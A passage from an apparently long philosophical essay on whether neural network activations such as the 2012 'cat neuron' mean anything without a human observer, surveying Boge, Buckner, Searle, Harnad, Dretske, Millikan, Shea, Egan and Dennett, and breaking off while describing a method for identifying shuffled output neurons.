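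Some patterns are too faint for people to notice. In a 2014 example, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but a network that had correctly classified it as a panda now classified it as a gibbon, with more confidence.

An algorithm chooses the noise by making each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever pushes the network further towards an error. To see why this can work, suppose, as a simplified case, that a picture has 40,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and a neuron adds them up with weights of either 0.01 or −0.01. The algorithm raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other pixel by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the sum, but together they add 4, which could easily be enough to change the answer.

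According to Freiesleben's summary, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such errors arise because networks learn patterns that reliably predict the correct class in new photographs but that people do not use. The added noise changes these patterns while leaving almost untouched everything that people rely on. A network that depends on these patterns has learned something real about photographs of pandas, though not what people mean by "panda".

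If the 2012 neuron had responded to a faint pattern of this kind, its top test pictures would still have been cats, so this is a real case of Räz's point that a set of examples fits more than one concept.

Freiesleben objects that the network gives too little weight to shape. Even if part of a panda has a texture typical of gibbons, he argues, the animal's shape should determine how it is classified. He also speculates that people use only a small share of the concepts that are useful for prediction.

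### Boge: stand-ins for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, the philosopher Boge (2024) argues that networks develop what he calls functional concept proxies, which can function as concepts in some situations but are not concepts. A colleague who votes on your behalf at a meeting is a similar kind of proxy, taking over one of your roles but not the others.

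Boge defines a proxy relative to a set of tasks. Some part or pattern of activity in a network is a proxy for the concept "cat" if

- in every task in the set, it plays the same causal roles as the concept would, and
- in at least one task outside the set, it does not.

The network's category might match the human one for sorting photographs, but it might not for working out that a hairless animal with a cat's skeleton is still a cat.

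Boge sets a fairly modest standard for a real concept, one that does not require language or consciousness. He draws on studies of Alex, a parrot that answered questions about whether objects had the same colour or shape, including objects it had never seen. On one account of these studies, having the concept "yellow" requires at least one other colour to contrast it with, and two contrasting properties of a different kind, such as round and square, that can combine with colours. Boge adds that a concept can grow by gaining links to other concepts. A student who has barely heard of genetics can link the idea to more and more concepts over the years, whereas a network is usually trained for a single fixed objective.

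His evidence comes partly from the picture-generating networks in which Bau and colleagues switched off tree neurons. Some neurons in these networks produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching those neurons off. No person would learn that bedrooms contain beds and violet smudges. Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between pixels, in which smudges were as much a part of bedrooms as beds were.

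The smudges are weaker evidence than Boge suggests. A person who draws badly may smudge every picture of a bed and still know what a bed is, so the network's smudges could come from poor drawing rather than faulty categories.

The altered panda better supports Boge's argument. He writes that if a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man because of a tiny amount of make-up, nobody would explain the failure by saying that the officer had an alien concept of the man. He also cites tests in which researchers added simulated snow to pictures. Heavier snow hid more of the object but did not always cause more errors, so the network's difficulties differed from those a person would have.

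Boge credits networks with developing their proxies themselves. An automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", but only because engineers built it that way, whereas nobody built a proxy for trees into the picture-generating network. His view therefore allows for a kind of discovery, although what the network discovers is less than a concept.

### Buckner: abstraction from examples

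The philosopher Buckner takes a more generous view in *Empiricism without Magic*. He argues that image networks form general categories from examples in much the way people do according to empiricist philosophers, who held that ideas come from experience.

John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle. Berkeley and David Hume thought people reason about one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest, but they could not explain how the mind picks a suitable one.

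Buckner's solution is that a general idea can be a region in a space, rather than a picture. Each point in the space is a possible input, and similar inputs are close together. Position, size and viewing angle make this difficult, because they change the pixels a great deal without changing the category. A cat from the front may look more like a dog from the front than like a cat from behind. The network has to transform the space, layer by layer, until the two cats are closer together.

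Suppose that two numbers describe each picture, one for the viewing angle and one for features that differ between cats and dogs:

| Picture | Before | After dividing the angle by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat from the front | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cat from behind | (10, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Dog from the front | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

At first the front-facing cat is 10 units from the other cat and 2 from the dog. Afterwards it is 1 unit from the other cat and still 2 from the dog. (A real network receives pixels, not a number for the angle, so it has a much harder job.)

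The angle is still there but matters less. Buckner also uses this to answer Hume's problem. If a network keeps such details, a related network can run the process roughly in reverse to produce a particular example. Researchers have generated pictures of chairs from many angles this way.

Buckner claims only that networks have "conceptualizations", his term for an individual's own ways of representing a category. He does not claim that they have concepts in the stricter sense, which requires agreement between people and a standard of correctness. As evidence that networks resemble people, he notes that the order in which categories are hard to learn tends to be similar for both, as does the order in which typical examples resemble each other.

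### Which findings would favour each view?

If Buckner is right, a network will still classify a cat as a cat from unfamiliar angles and in unfamiliar places, and the same knowledge can help generate new examples. If Boge is right, the network will abruptly fail when the task changes, and links to other concepts will be missing or will lead to things unrelated to the category.

Altered pictures seem to favour Boge, and Buckner accepts that they limit the comparison between networks and people. But he replies that a model need not match human vision in every detail or on unnatural pictures. A theory of grammar, for example, can fail to predict the mistakes people make when they are short of oxygen without being refuted. Buckner has also pointed to experiments in which people could guess which wrong answer a network would give for an altered picture. Boge responds that the experiments used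 a selection of pictures on which people and networks still roughly agree.

In Lu and colleagues' networks, staged training raised accuracy from 11% to 39% under one strong form of attack. Networks' vulnerability to such attacks therefore depends partly on how people train them, though 39% is still far below human accuracy.

Boge's point about missing links needs a different kind of test, one that checks whether models can combine concepts they seem to have. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a critical commentary on Buckner's later work, collects results from such tests. It reports that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, got more than 92% right on single descriptions such as "red cube". With two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, CLIP got 31.4% right on new combinations, and with relations such as "cube behind cylinder" it got none right. In another study,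 people judged that only 22.2% of DALL-E 2's pictures matched descriptions of how objects or people were related.

These systems are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but they are still useful as a standard of evidence. A model that identifies cubes but can't tell which of two objects is behind the other has a category of cubes but lacks some of the abilities that normally come with the concept. Boge expected it to be more reasonable to speak of concepts in systems that combine several kinds of input.

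Buckner and Boge disagree less than it first appears, because Buckner does not claim that networks have full concepts and Boge does not deny that they form useful categories. The altered pictures matter a great deal to whether the network's category is the same as ours, since two categories are the same only if they have the same members, including unusual ones. They matter much less to whether the network has abstracted anything from its examples.

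### Categories that people did not have

If networks can use patterns that people don't, they may also find categories that people lack but would want. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's unintended cues. An actually smart Hans would get the answers right for good reasons that nobody understood.

His examples come from physics. In one study, researchers trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated data. They did not give it the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from other measurements. When they reweighted the data so that the mass no longer carried any information, the network did no better than guessing in the simpler of two cases, so it had evidently been using that information.

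Another network, SciNet, received a pendulum's past positions and learned to predict later ones. It had to pass the information through three internal neurons. After training, one neuron varied with the strength of the spring force in the pendulum's equation and another with the damping, which slows the swing, although nobody had given SciNet either quantity. The third neuron was barely active, because two numbers were enough to predict the motion.

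The researchers could easily identify the two neurons because they already knew which quantities to compare them with. If they hadn't known this, the neurons would still have tracked the same properties of the pendulum and led to the same predictions, but people might not have known what the neurons were for.

Researchers drew chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and taught them to grandmasters. Freiesleben counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that definition, an idea from AlphaZero can become a human concept during a lesson, without any change to the program's weights.

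This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a neuron or pattern means nothing until someone matches it to a category they already have, because people could be taught the pattern without having such a category. As with the neurons López-Rubio discusses, people chose which patterns to keep, so the ideas that reach grandmasters are not a fair sample of what the program uses. A critic can also say that the pattern merely guided good moves and became an idea only when a grandmaster understood it. But this changes the original claim, because meaning now depends on someone's understanding rather than on a category people already had.

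## What would make an activation mean "cat" without an observer?

If a grandmaster can learn an idea from AlphaZero that no person had before, did the program's activations already mean something? The same question arises for a neuron that responds to cats. One answer is that its activations mean nothing until someone interprets them.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose a classifier's third output neuron responds to cats and its seventh responds to dogs. A separate list tells the program which word to display when each neuron has the highest output. If someone exchanges "cat" and "dog" on the list, the program will display "dog" for a photograph of a cat, but every weight and activation in the network will be the same as before. A critic can argue from this as follows:

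1. The word for a neuron can change while everything inside the network stays the same.
2. So nothing inside the network determines what the neuron's activation means.
3. If nothing inside the network determines the meaning, the people who interpret the network do.
4. So the activation means "cat" only because someone interprets it that way.

The swap doesn't establish step 2 by itself. If someone exchanges the labels on a hot tap and a cold tap, hot water still comes out of the same tap, and the labels are now wrong. In the same way, users would rightly complain that the program was calling cats dogs, because the third neuron still responds to cats.

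Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers often use "feature" for both. The word on the list is a third thing, a name that people use for the content, and changing the name need not change the content.

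A better argument for step 2 is that the network's arithmetic would be the same if the numbers it receives were rainfall measurements from a grid of weather stations instead of the brightness of pixels. The third neuron would then have a high output for certain patterns of rain. So the arithmetic alone does not connect the neuron with cats.

Step 3 is much weaker, because people's interpretations are not the only facts outside the network. Cats caused many of the third neuron's activations, training on pictures of cats adjusted it, and a pet door might open when it fires. Swapping two words on a list changes none of these facts. The main theories of how content can exist without observers build on facts like these.

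### Searle: symbols need someone to assign them

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a person who knows no Chinese could follow rules for answering Chinese messages and still not understand a word. Searle (1990) later argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that even the symbols in a computer depend on an observer.

Computer scientists define digital computation in terms of 0s and 1s, but nobody who opens a computer will find any. Engineers have to decide which physical states count as which. Searle takes from the philosopher Ned Block the example of a machine that uses 4 and 7 volts. Suppose one of its circuits outputs 7 volts when both inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise:

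| Inputs in volts | Output in volts | If 7 volts counts as 1 | If 4 volts counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

The circuit can compute "and" or "or" with the same physics, depending on which voltage counts as 1. If 7 volts counts as 1, it computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 4 volts counts as 1, it computes "or", because one input of 1 is enough to make the output 1.

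Searle concluded that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", where syntax means the symbols and the rules for handling them. He held that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude walls, for example by requiring the right causal relations between states, but he thought someone would still have to treat the states as symbols.

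Searle contrasted computation with the pumping of the heart and photosynthesis in leaves, which go on whatever anyone thinks of them. But the output of the circuit above is also at 7 volts only when both inputs are, however people read it. Similarly, a voltage in a chip may rise whenever a camera faces a cat, and this is as much a physical fact as the pumping of a heart. Searle's argument might therefore show that the cat neuron's number, 0.9, is observer-relative, but it doesn't show that the causal link between the cat and the chip is.

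Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, thinks Searle was right about computers but wrong to speak of observers. A chair that nobody has ever sat on is still a chair, because someone made it to be one. In Preston's view, what a device computes likewise depends on how its designers assigned 0 and 1 to its states. Preston compares this to money, since a piece of paper is currency only if a central bank gave it that status, whatever anyone looking at it thinks. Two countries could even give the same piece of paper different values, so that it was one dollar and five pounds at once.

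If the same is true of meaning, a classifier's output neuron would still stand for cats when nobody is observing it, because its designers assigned it to them. This doesn't apply to the 2012 neuron, since nobody had assigned it to anything before training.

Ronald Endicott separates two of Searle's claims in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996). The earlier claim is that a machine's physical states and symbols don't determine what the symbols mean, and the later one is that the machine may not really have symbols. The label swap supports only the earlier claim. Someone can accept that a network computes and still ask why its computations are about cats.

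### Harnad: meaning borrowed from people

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this question about symbolic computer programs in 1990. He asked how the meaning of a program's symbols could be intrinsic to the program, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024), which is known as the symbol grounding problem. Harnad compared the program's situation to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A learner who looks up the character for "cat" finds more characters, and each of those leads to others. The learner could learn all these connections without finding out that any of them concerned an animal.

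Harnad's solution was to base symbols on two kinds of sensory representation, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains. One preserves the shapes of things as they appear to the senses, and the other picks out the features that members of a category share. He expected neural networks to be good at providing these. A neuron that separates cat faces from other pictures therefore looks more like part of Harnad's solution than an example of his problem.

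However, Harnad did not think adding pictures to a language model's training would be enough. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he argued in 2024 that this only replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image dictionary, because the network receives the images as statistical encodings too. But the retina also turns light into coded signals, so the objection depends on another difference between an eye and a camera. One possibility is that an animal can act on what it sees and find out whether it was right.

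Coelho Mollo and Millière have a more basic objection to Harnad's solution. Connecting the word "cat" to an internal picture of a cat only links two representations. We would still need to explain what makes the picture a picture of a cat, just as we did for the word.

### Who interprets the observer?

López-Rubio cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's 2019 book on artificial intelligence for the view that a person has to evaluate whether a network's classification is semantically relevant, meaning whether it corresponds to a distinction that matters. López-Rubio similarly claims that only people can link a visual category to a concept. Both claims concern who judges the match, not what creates it. A doctor has to judge whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, but the tumour was there before the doctor looked. The activations could likewise have had a content before anyone evaluated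 them.

The claim that every physical state needs an interpreter to have meaning also leads to a regress. Researchers interpret the cat neuron using their brains, which are physical too. If their brain states also need an interpreter, that interpreter's brain states need another, and so on without end. Something must therefore have meaning without an interpreter.

Searle argues that brains have meaning of their own because of their causal powers, while a computer running a program has only the meaning that people give it. He allows that an artificial system could have its own meaning if it duplicated those powers, and denies only that running a program is enough. But he doesn't specify which causal powers matter, so his account doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular machine has them. Moisl, in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, accepts Searle's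 argument about computers but holds that a network trained to reproduce its input can have content without an observer, because the similarities among its internal states match those among its inputs.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette has raised an objection about brains that closely resembles the critics' objection about networks. In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), he argues that the "codes" neuroscientists report are usually correspondences that the experimenter can see but the brain can't. Suppose researchers play sounds from different directions at a fixed volume, and a neuron fires 10 times for a sound on the left, 20 for one straight ahead and 30 for one on the right. They can work out the direction from the number of spikes. But if louder sounds also produce more spikes, 20 spikes could come from a loud sound on the left or a quiet one on the right. The researchers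 can still tell the direction because they set the volume, but the rest of the brain receives only the spikes.

The threshold for the 2012 cat neuron depended on the experimenters in the same way. Le and colleagues could treat a high activation as a sign of a cat face because they knew what the test set contained. On ordinary video, the same activation would usually have had another cause.

Brette's argument makes it hard to raise the observer objection against machines alone. If a correspondence that only an experimenter can see doesn't give an artificial neuron a meaning, it doesn't give one to a cell in the visual cortex either. Most people believe brains represent cats, so they need an account of representation based on more than such correspondences. A network might meet its conditions too.

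### Dretske: meaning as information

Smoke means fire, and the rings of a tree indicate its age, whether or not anyone sees them. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build a theory of content from relations like these. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he defined what it takes for a signal r to carry the information that some object s is F:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

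Here k is what the receiver already knows. For example, a neuron's firing carries the information that there is a cat if k alone leaves this uncertain and the firing makes it certain. No one has to interpret the firing for this to be true.

The definition is too strict for nearly any real neuron to meet. In the earlier illustration with the 2012 test set, firing raised the probability of a cat from 35% to 65%, so by this definition it never carried the information that there was a cat. Researchers usually use a weaker definition, under which a state carries information about anything it statistically depends on. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe this as the least restrictive of three views of representation and note that it is fairly common in machine learning. By this standard, the 2012 neuron represented cats, but it also represented fur, whiskers and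 probably sofas, if cats in the pictures often sat on them.

Both versions have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a neuron fires for every cat and also for foxes, but for nothing else. Its firing guarantees only that there is a cat or a fox, so by Dretske's definition this is the information it carries. If the neuron means what it carries information about, it means "cat or fox", and firing for a fox is correct, although it seems natural to say that the neuron means "cat" and is wrong about foxes. The same reasoning turns every apparent mistake into part of the meaning. If the neuron also fires for a fur hat, it means "cat, fox or fur hat". But a representation has to be able to be inaccurate, so a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything.

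Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The weaker notion of information doesn't solve it. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prisms that swap left and right. At first the person reaches to the wrong side for a cup, apparently because the visual system misrepresents where it is. But each position of the cup still produces its own internal state, so the state carries as much information about the position as it would without the prisms. The amount of information can't explain the mistake.

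Dretske's first solution was to separate learning from later use. While a child is learning the word "cat", a teacher corrects the child's mistakes until an internal state occurs only for cats. The state keeps the meaning it acquired then, so if a fox later causes it, the child is mistaken. Jerry Fodor objected that if the child had seen a fox during the lessons, the fox would have caused the state too. So even then, the state carried only the information that there was a cat or a fox.

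Fodor's objection is easy to test in a network. Researchers can save the network's weights at the end of training and show it a fox. If the neuron fires, training did not produce a state that occurs only for cats, whatever the training pictures contained.

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives a different answer, based on functions. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" while the tank empties is wrong because its function is still to show how much fuel there is. If a neuron can have a function like this without anyone assigning it, the neuron can be wrong too.

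### Millikan and Shea: meaning as function

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Many philosophers of biology therefore say that the heart's function is to pump blood. A heart that stops still has that function and is failing to perform it, and neither fact depends on an observer.

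Ruth Millikan applied this idea to meaning in the 1980s. In her theory, a signal's content depends especially on the mechanism that uses it, its "consumer". A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. The mechanism that moves its tongue exists because it fed earlier frogs, which it could do only when there was food in front of them. So the signal that triggers this mechanism means something like "food there". If an experimenter rolls a lead pellet past the frog, the signal is false.

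Reliability hardly matters in this theory. An animal that hides from a hundred harmless shadows and one hawk may survive because it hid from the hawk, so the state that makes it hide can mean "hawk" although it is usually wrong. Likewise, when cats are rare, a neuron may be right only 3% of the time it fires, and this alone would not prevent it from meaning "cat".

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends the approach to learning within an individual's lifetime, which is closer to what happens in a network. For Shea, what an internal state represents depends on which of its relations to the world explain how the system came to succeed at its task. If a neuron correlates with both cats and sofas, but only its correlation with cats explains why the system got its answers right, the neuron represents cats.

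Training a classifier gives a precise version of this. Let p be the output of the "cat" neuron, between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the picture's label is "cat" and 0 otherwise. With the usual measure of error, a small increase in the neuron's weighted sum changes the error at the rate

p − y

If the output is 0.7 for a cat, the rate is −0.3, which means that raising the output would reduce the error, so training raises it. If the output is 0.7 for a fox, the rate is 0.7 and training lowers the output. A high output for a fox therefore counts as a mistake in the training process itself, and many such corrections produced the neuron's current weights. If the trained neuron still fires for some foxes, it is failing to do what training shaped it to do.

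The answer is less clear if no training picture contained a fox, because training never corrected the neuron for firing at one. "Cat" and "cat or fox" then fit its history equally well. A similar dispute exists about frogs. Karen Neander, who also based content on function, held that the frog's signal means "small, dark and moving" rather than "food", because that is what the cells in its visual system respond to. Coelho Mollo and Millière are not very worried about such cases, because they regard theories of content as scientific explanations and think it is a mistake to demand that a theory always give one exact content.

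A strange consequence of the theory is that two identical networks can differ in whether their activations mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a perfect copy of a living person. In their version, someone sets a network's weights at random and, by chance, gets exactly the weights of a trained language model. The two models would give the same answers to every question. Yet the untrained one's activations would mean nothing, because training did not select them for anything and so there is no standard for whether they are right or wrong. They could acquire content fairly soon if someone then trained the network.

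Many people find this hard to accept, since the two networks are physically alike. It also shows that under the theory, as in the label-swap argument, nothing inside the network determines what its activations mean. But it doesn't follow that an observer does, because the network's history may determine their meaning.

### The vector grounding problem

Language models are a harder case, because they train mainly on text and may never receive even a picture of a cat. They encode words as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and compute more vectors from them. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how these vectors could be about anything outside language, and call this the vector grounding problem.

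They illustrate the doubt with a thought experiment from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people. Its replies about coconuts seem sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and doesn't know that the signals are about anything.

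Researchers use "grounding" in several senses. It can mean connecting a word to things in the world, to sensory representations, to other words, to what speakers have agreed on in conversation, or to a database of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the connection to things in the world solves the problem, because the other kinds either connect representations with each other or take their content for granted. They set two conditions for it, which they draw from theories such as Millikan's and Shea's:

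- The state carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

They think language models meet the condition about information because people who have seen cats wrote much of the text the models are trained on. Similarly, most people can refer to enriched uranium even though they have never been near it.

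Selection is more difficult, because a model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Their main argument concerns the later stage, in which developers reward a model for helpful and factually accurate answers. Whether "cats have retractable claws" is accurate depends on cats, not on what usually follows the word "cats". This training therefore tends to preserve internal states that help the model get such facts right. The model doesn't always have to be accurate, because a state can have the function of tracking cats and sometimes fail to do so.

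More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can be enough in some narrow domains. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on move records from the board game Othello. It developed activation directions that represented whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers changed a square in this internal record from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Tracking the board helps predict legal moves, which would explain why training favoured these activations.

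Based on this theory, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, a poor candidate for content about the world, because its training didn't require its internal states to track the world beyond the data. They say the same of a robot whose language model gives instructions to a separate control system but never learns from the results. They later wrote in a blog post that newer robot models are a more interesting case, because training connects what the models perceive with whether their actions succeed.

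These arguments depend on people, who write the text, judge the answers and decide what counts as success. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this dependence explains how the activations got their content, not whether they have any. A child also learns what uranium is from other people, but the child's thoughts about uranium are still its own.

In comments on the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causes changes nothing in principle. The authors can accept the point about understanding, since they claim only that activations can have content, as cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. Wojciech Kryszak's comment is harder to answer. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they do the right thing, so the theory may give a controller's settings content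 too. Defenders can accept this and say that a controller has very simple content, but then having content is a much smaller achievement than it sounded.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in its final journal form in February 2026. A few months later, Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agreed that the connection to the world is the relevant kind of grounding but maintained that the problem remains unsolved. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compared language models with several theories of representation, including ones based on information and function. They concluded that the models have internal representations, but left open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require.

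### Egan and Dennett: content as a description

Frances Egan thinks both sides expect too much of content. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she argues that a computational theory of vision mainly identifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes. Saying that the mechanism detects edges is a "gloss", an informal addition that connects the mathematics to the ability scientists want to explain. The mechanism would compute the same function if its inputs came from something other than edges.

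The 2012 neuron fits this description well. Its mathematical account is a long formula of weighted sums, squares, square roots and divisions, with no term for cats. "It detects cat faces" is a gloss that helps people understand what the formula does with photographs. In Egan's view the gloss depends on people's interests, but some glosses are better than others. "It detects teapots", for example, would be useless for predicting what the neuron does. A critic of Egan can then ask what makes the cat gloss better. The answer seems to involve the neuron's relations to real cats, and other theories hold that such relations fix content.

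Some researchers doubt that it is useful to describe even brain activity as representing things. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that scientists can often explain and predict just as much by treating neural activity only as a causal link between stimulus and behaviour. They want stronger evidence before anyone speaks of representation, such as evidence of how later computations use the neural activity.

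In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett defended a position between realism and the view that content is just a useful way of talking. He held that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full list. People may be able to see the pattern only from a certain point of view, which he called a stance, but the description is shorter regardless of their opinions.

The illustrative figures for the 2012 test set show how strong the pattern was. The neuron fired for 9,159 of the 28,409 pictures, so listing every firing takes 9,159 entries. Someone who already knows which pictures show cats can instead say "it fires for cats" and list the exceptions, which are 4,000 cats that it missed and 3,159 other pictures that made it fire. That list has 7,159 entries, only 2,000 fewer, so the pattern is real but fairly weak. The shorter list is useful only to someone who can recognise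 cats, so the pattern is visible only from a stance.

Dennett also questioned whether even a complete history would settle what a state means. His 1987 example was a drinks machine that enters a certain state when it receives an American quarter. A Panamanian quarter-balboa puts it in the same state, which counts as a mistake in the United States. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, entering that state in response to one becomes correct. Dennett argued that there is no deeper fact about what the state really means, and that the same is true of states in people's brains.

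The neuron that fires for both cats and foxes could be moved in the same way, from a pet door to a henhouse alarm. Firing for a fox is a mistake on the pet door but a success in the alarm, because cats and foxes may both endanger the chickens. A follower of Millikan can say that the neuron has acquired a new consumer and therefore a new function. But if the move happens overnight and nobody retrains the network, it is hard to say when the meaning changes.

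### Applying the theories to three neurons

The theories disagree more about some parts of a network than others. The table compares the 2012 neuron, the "cat" output neuron of an ordinary classifier, and a feature that responds to cats in a model that speaks or controls a robot.

| Account of meaning | The 2012 neuron | A classifier's output neuron | A feature in a model that speaks or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
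| Searle: people supply it | "Cat" only because researchers read it that way | "Cat" because engineers set it up that way | "Cat" only for the people who read the output or watch the robot |
| Harnad: the senses ground symbols | Possibly part of the grounding for a word, but there is no word | Linked to a word, but only by a list outside the network | Weak for text or pictures alone, better for a robot that perceives and acts |
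| Dretske (1981): what it guarantees | Not "cat", because firing leaves too much doubt | "Cat" only if it never fires for anything else | Whatever its activation guarantees, which may only be a word |
| Millikan and Shea: what it is for | Probably not "cat" | "Cat", or "what labellers call a cat" | "Cat", if training kept it because tracking cats led to success |
| Egan: a gloss on the mathematics | A useful gloss | A useful gloss | A useful gloss that also helps explain behaviour |
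| Dennett: a real pattern | A weak pattern | A strong pattern if the classifier is accurate | A strong pattern if it helps predict what the model does |
| Brette: a match that experimenters see | A match with a particular test set | A match with labelled pictures | A match with cats does not by itself explain the feature's effects |

Theories based on function have the most trouble with the 2012 neuron. Training reduced the reconstruction error and the total activity of the pooling neurons, so it never corrected the neuron for firing at a fox. If the same filters helped to reconstruct foxes, firing at a fox counted as no worse than firing at a cat. The network also made no use of the neuron's output after training, so that output had no consumer in Millikan's sense.

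A defender could borrow Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about Othello-GPT. Ears, eyes and muzzles appear together in pictures because there are cats, so a network that has to encode pictures compactly may do so better by tracking cats. But a stuffed toy that looked exactly like a cat would produce the same pixels, and encoding it the same way would have worked just as well. The training therefore supports a content such as "this arrangement of light and dark" better than it supports "cat". For the same reason, it would be odd to say that the 2012 neuron has content about cats but CLIP doesn't, when the neuron's training didn't even include captions.

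Dretske's later theory has the same difficulty, because it also requires a function. Only the weaker notion of information clearly connects the neuron with cats, and it also connects the neuron with many other things. The observer account avoids these problems, but it implies that the neuron's selectivity for cats is meaningless, even though that selectivity arose before anyone looked for it.

The classifier's output neuron has a clearer function, but that function comes from labels people wrote. If they had consistently labelled foxes as cats, training would have made the neuron activate for foxes. So perhaps its function is to predict what people would write, and its content is "picture that people label 'cat'" rather than "cat". Both contents fit most photographs equally well, but they differ when the labellers make a mistake. If a photograph of a fox is labelled "cat", a neuron that stays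 inactive is correct if its content is "cat", but incorrect if its content is the label. The training error is calculated from the label alone, which favours the second content. One could reply that the labellers were trying to identify cats, but then the neuron's content depends on what people intended.

Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" on all the training pictures would have made the third neuron respond to dogs, so on a theory based on function, its content would have been different. The neuron would still have responded to cats if the labels had been swapped only on the display list.

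A feature in a model that speaks or acts can meet more of the conditions, because later parts of the network may use it and its errors can have consequences. Suppose a robot learns to put out food for cats, and its training rewards it only when a cat eats. If a feature triggers the feeding and a fox takes the food, the robot has failed by a standard that depends on which animal ate, not on how anyone labelled a picture. For a language model, researchers would first have to rule out that the feature tracks the word "cat" rather than the animal. They could test whether the feature also responds to descriptions of cats that never use the word, and whether changing it has the expected effect on what the model says about cats.

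Asking about one feature at a time may also be a mistake. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Shea argues in a new paper that if a system is an agent, its representations have to fit together reasonably well, and it needs some way to keep them consistent. If a robot's "cat" feature led it to feed an animal and its "fox" feature led it to chase the same animal away, we would have little reason to say that either feature meant what its name suggested. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that when a language model works with a memory, tools and a planning program, it is unclear whether the model alone or the whole system has the content.

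They also point out that a network's contents may not match human concepts at all, even though people produced its training data. Suppose training had rewarded the feeding robot whenever any animal ate the food. If cats and hedgehogs both did, the feature that controls the feeding might represent animals that will eat from the bowl. This content would not need an observer, but it would not be "cat" either. A researcher who tested the feature only on cats and foxes could easily give it the wrong name.

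## Can a neuron's meaning be found without a human naming it?

A person who names a neuron can get the name wrong, and a critic can object that even a good name belongs to the person, not the network. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to identify what a neuron or a pattern of activation stands for without a person inspecting it. Some compare the relations inside a network with those inside another system. Others have a language model describe the activations in words. All of these methods depend on human knowledge, though not always at the same step.

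### Identifying neurons in a shuffled network

Lässig trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, then shuffled their ten output neurons. Lässig's method for finding out which neuron stands for which digit uses only the weights, without showing the network any images.

Each output neuron has 50 weights, one for every neuron in the layer below. Two output neurons with similar weights rely on the same lower neurons, which one would expect for digits that share strokes, such as 3 and 8. Lässig measured the similarity of every pair by the angle between their lists of weights (cosine similarity), which gives 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. Averaging these similarities over five networks whose digits were known produced a reference table. The method then looks for the order of the shuffled neurons that makes their similarities fit the reference best:

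σ̂ = the order σ that minimises ‖G_ref − P_σ G_test P_σᵀ‖

G_ref is the reference table, G_test is the table for the shuffled network, and P_σ rearranges the rows and columns of G_test into the order σ. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences.

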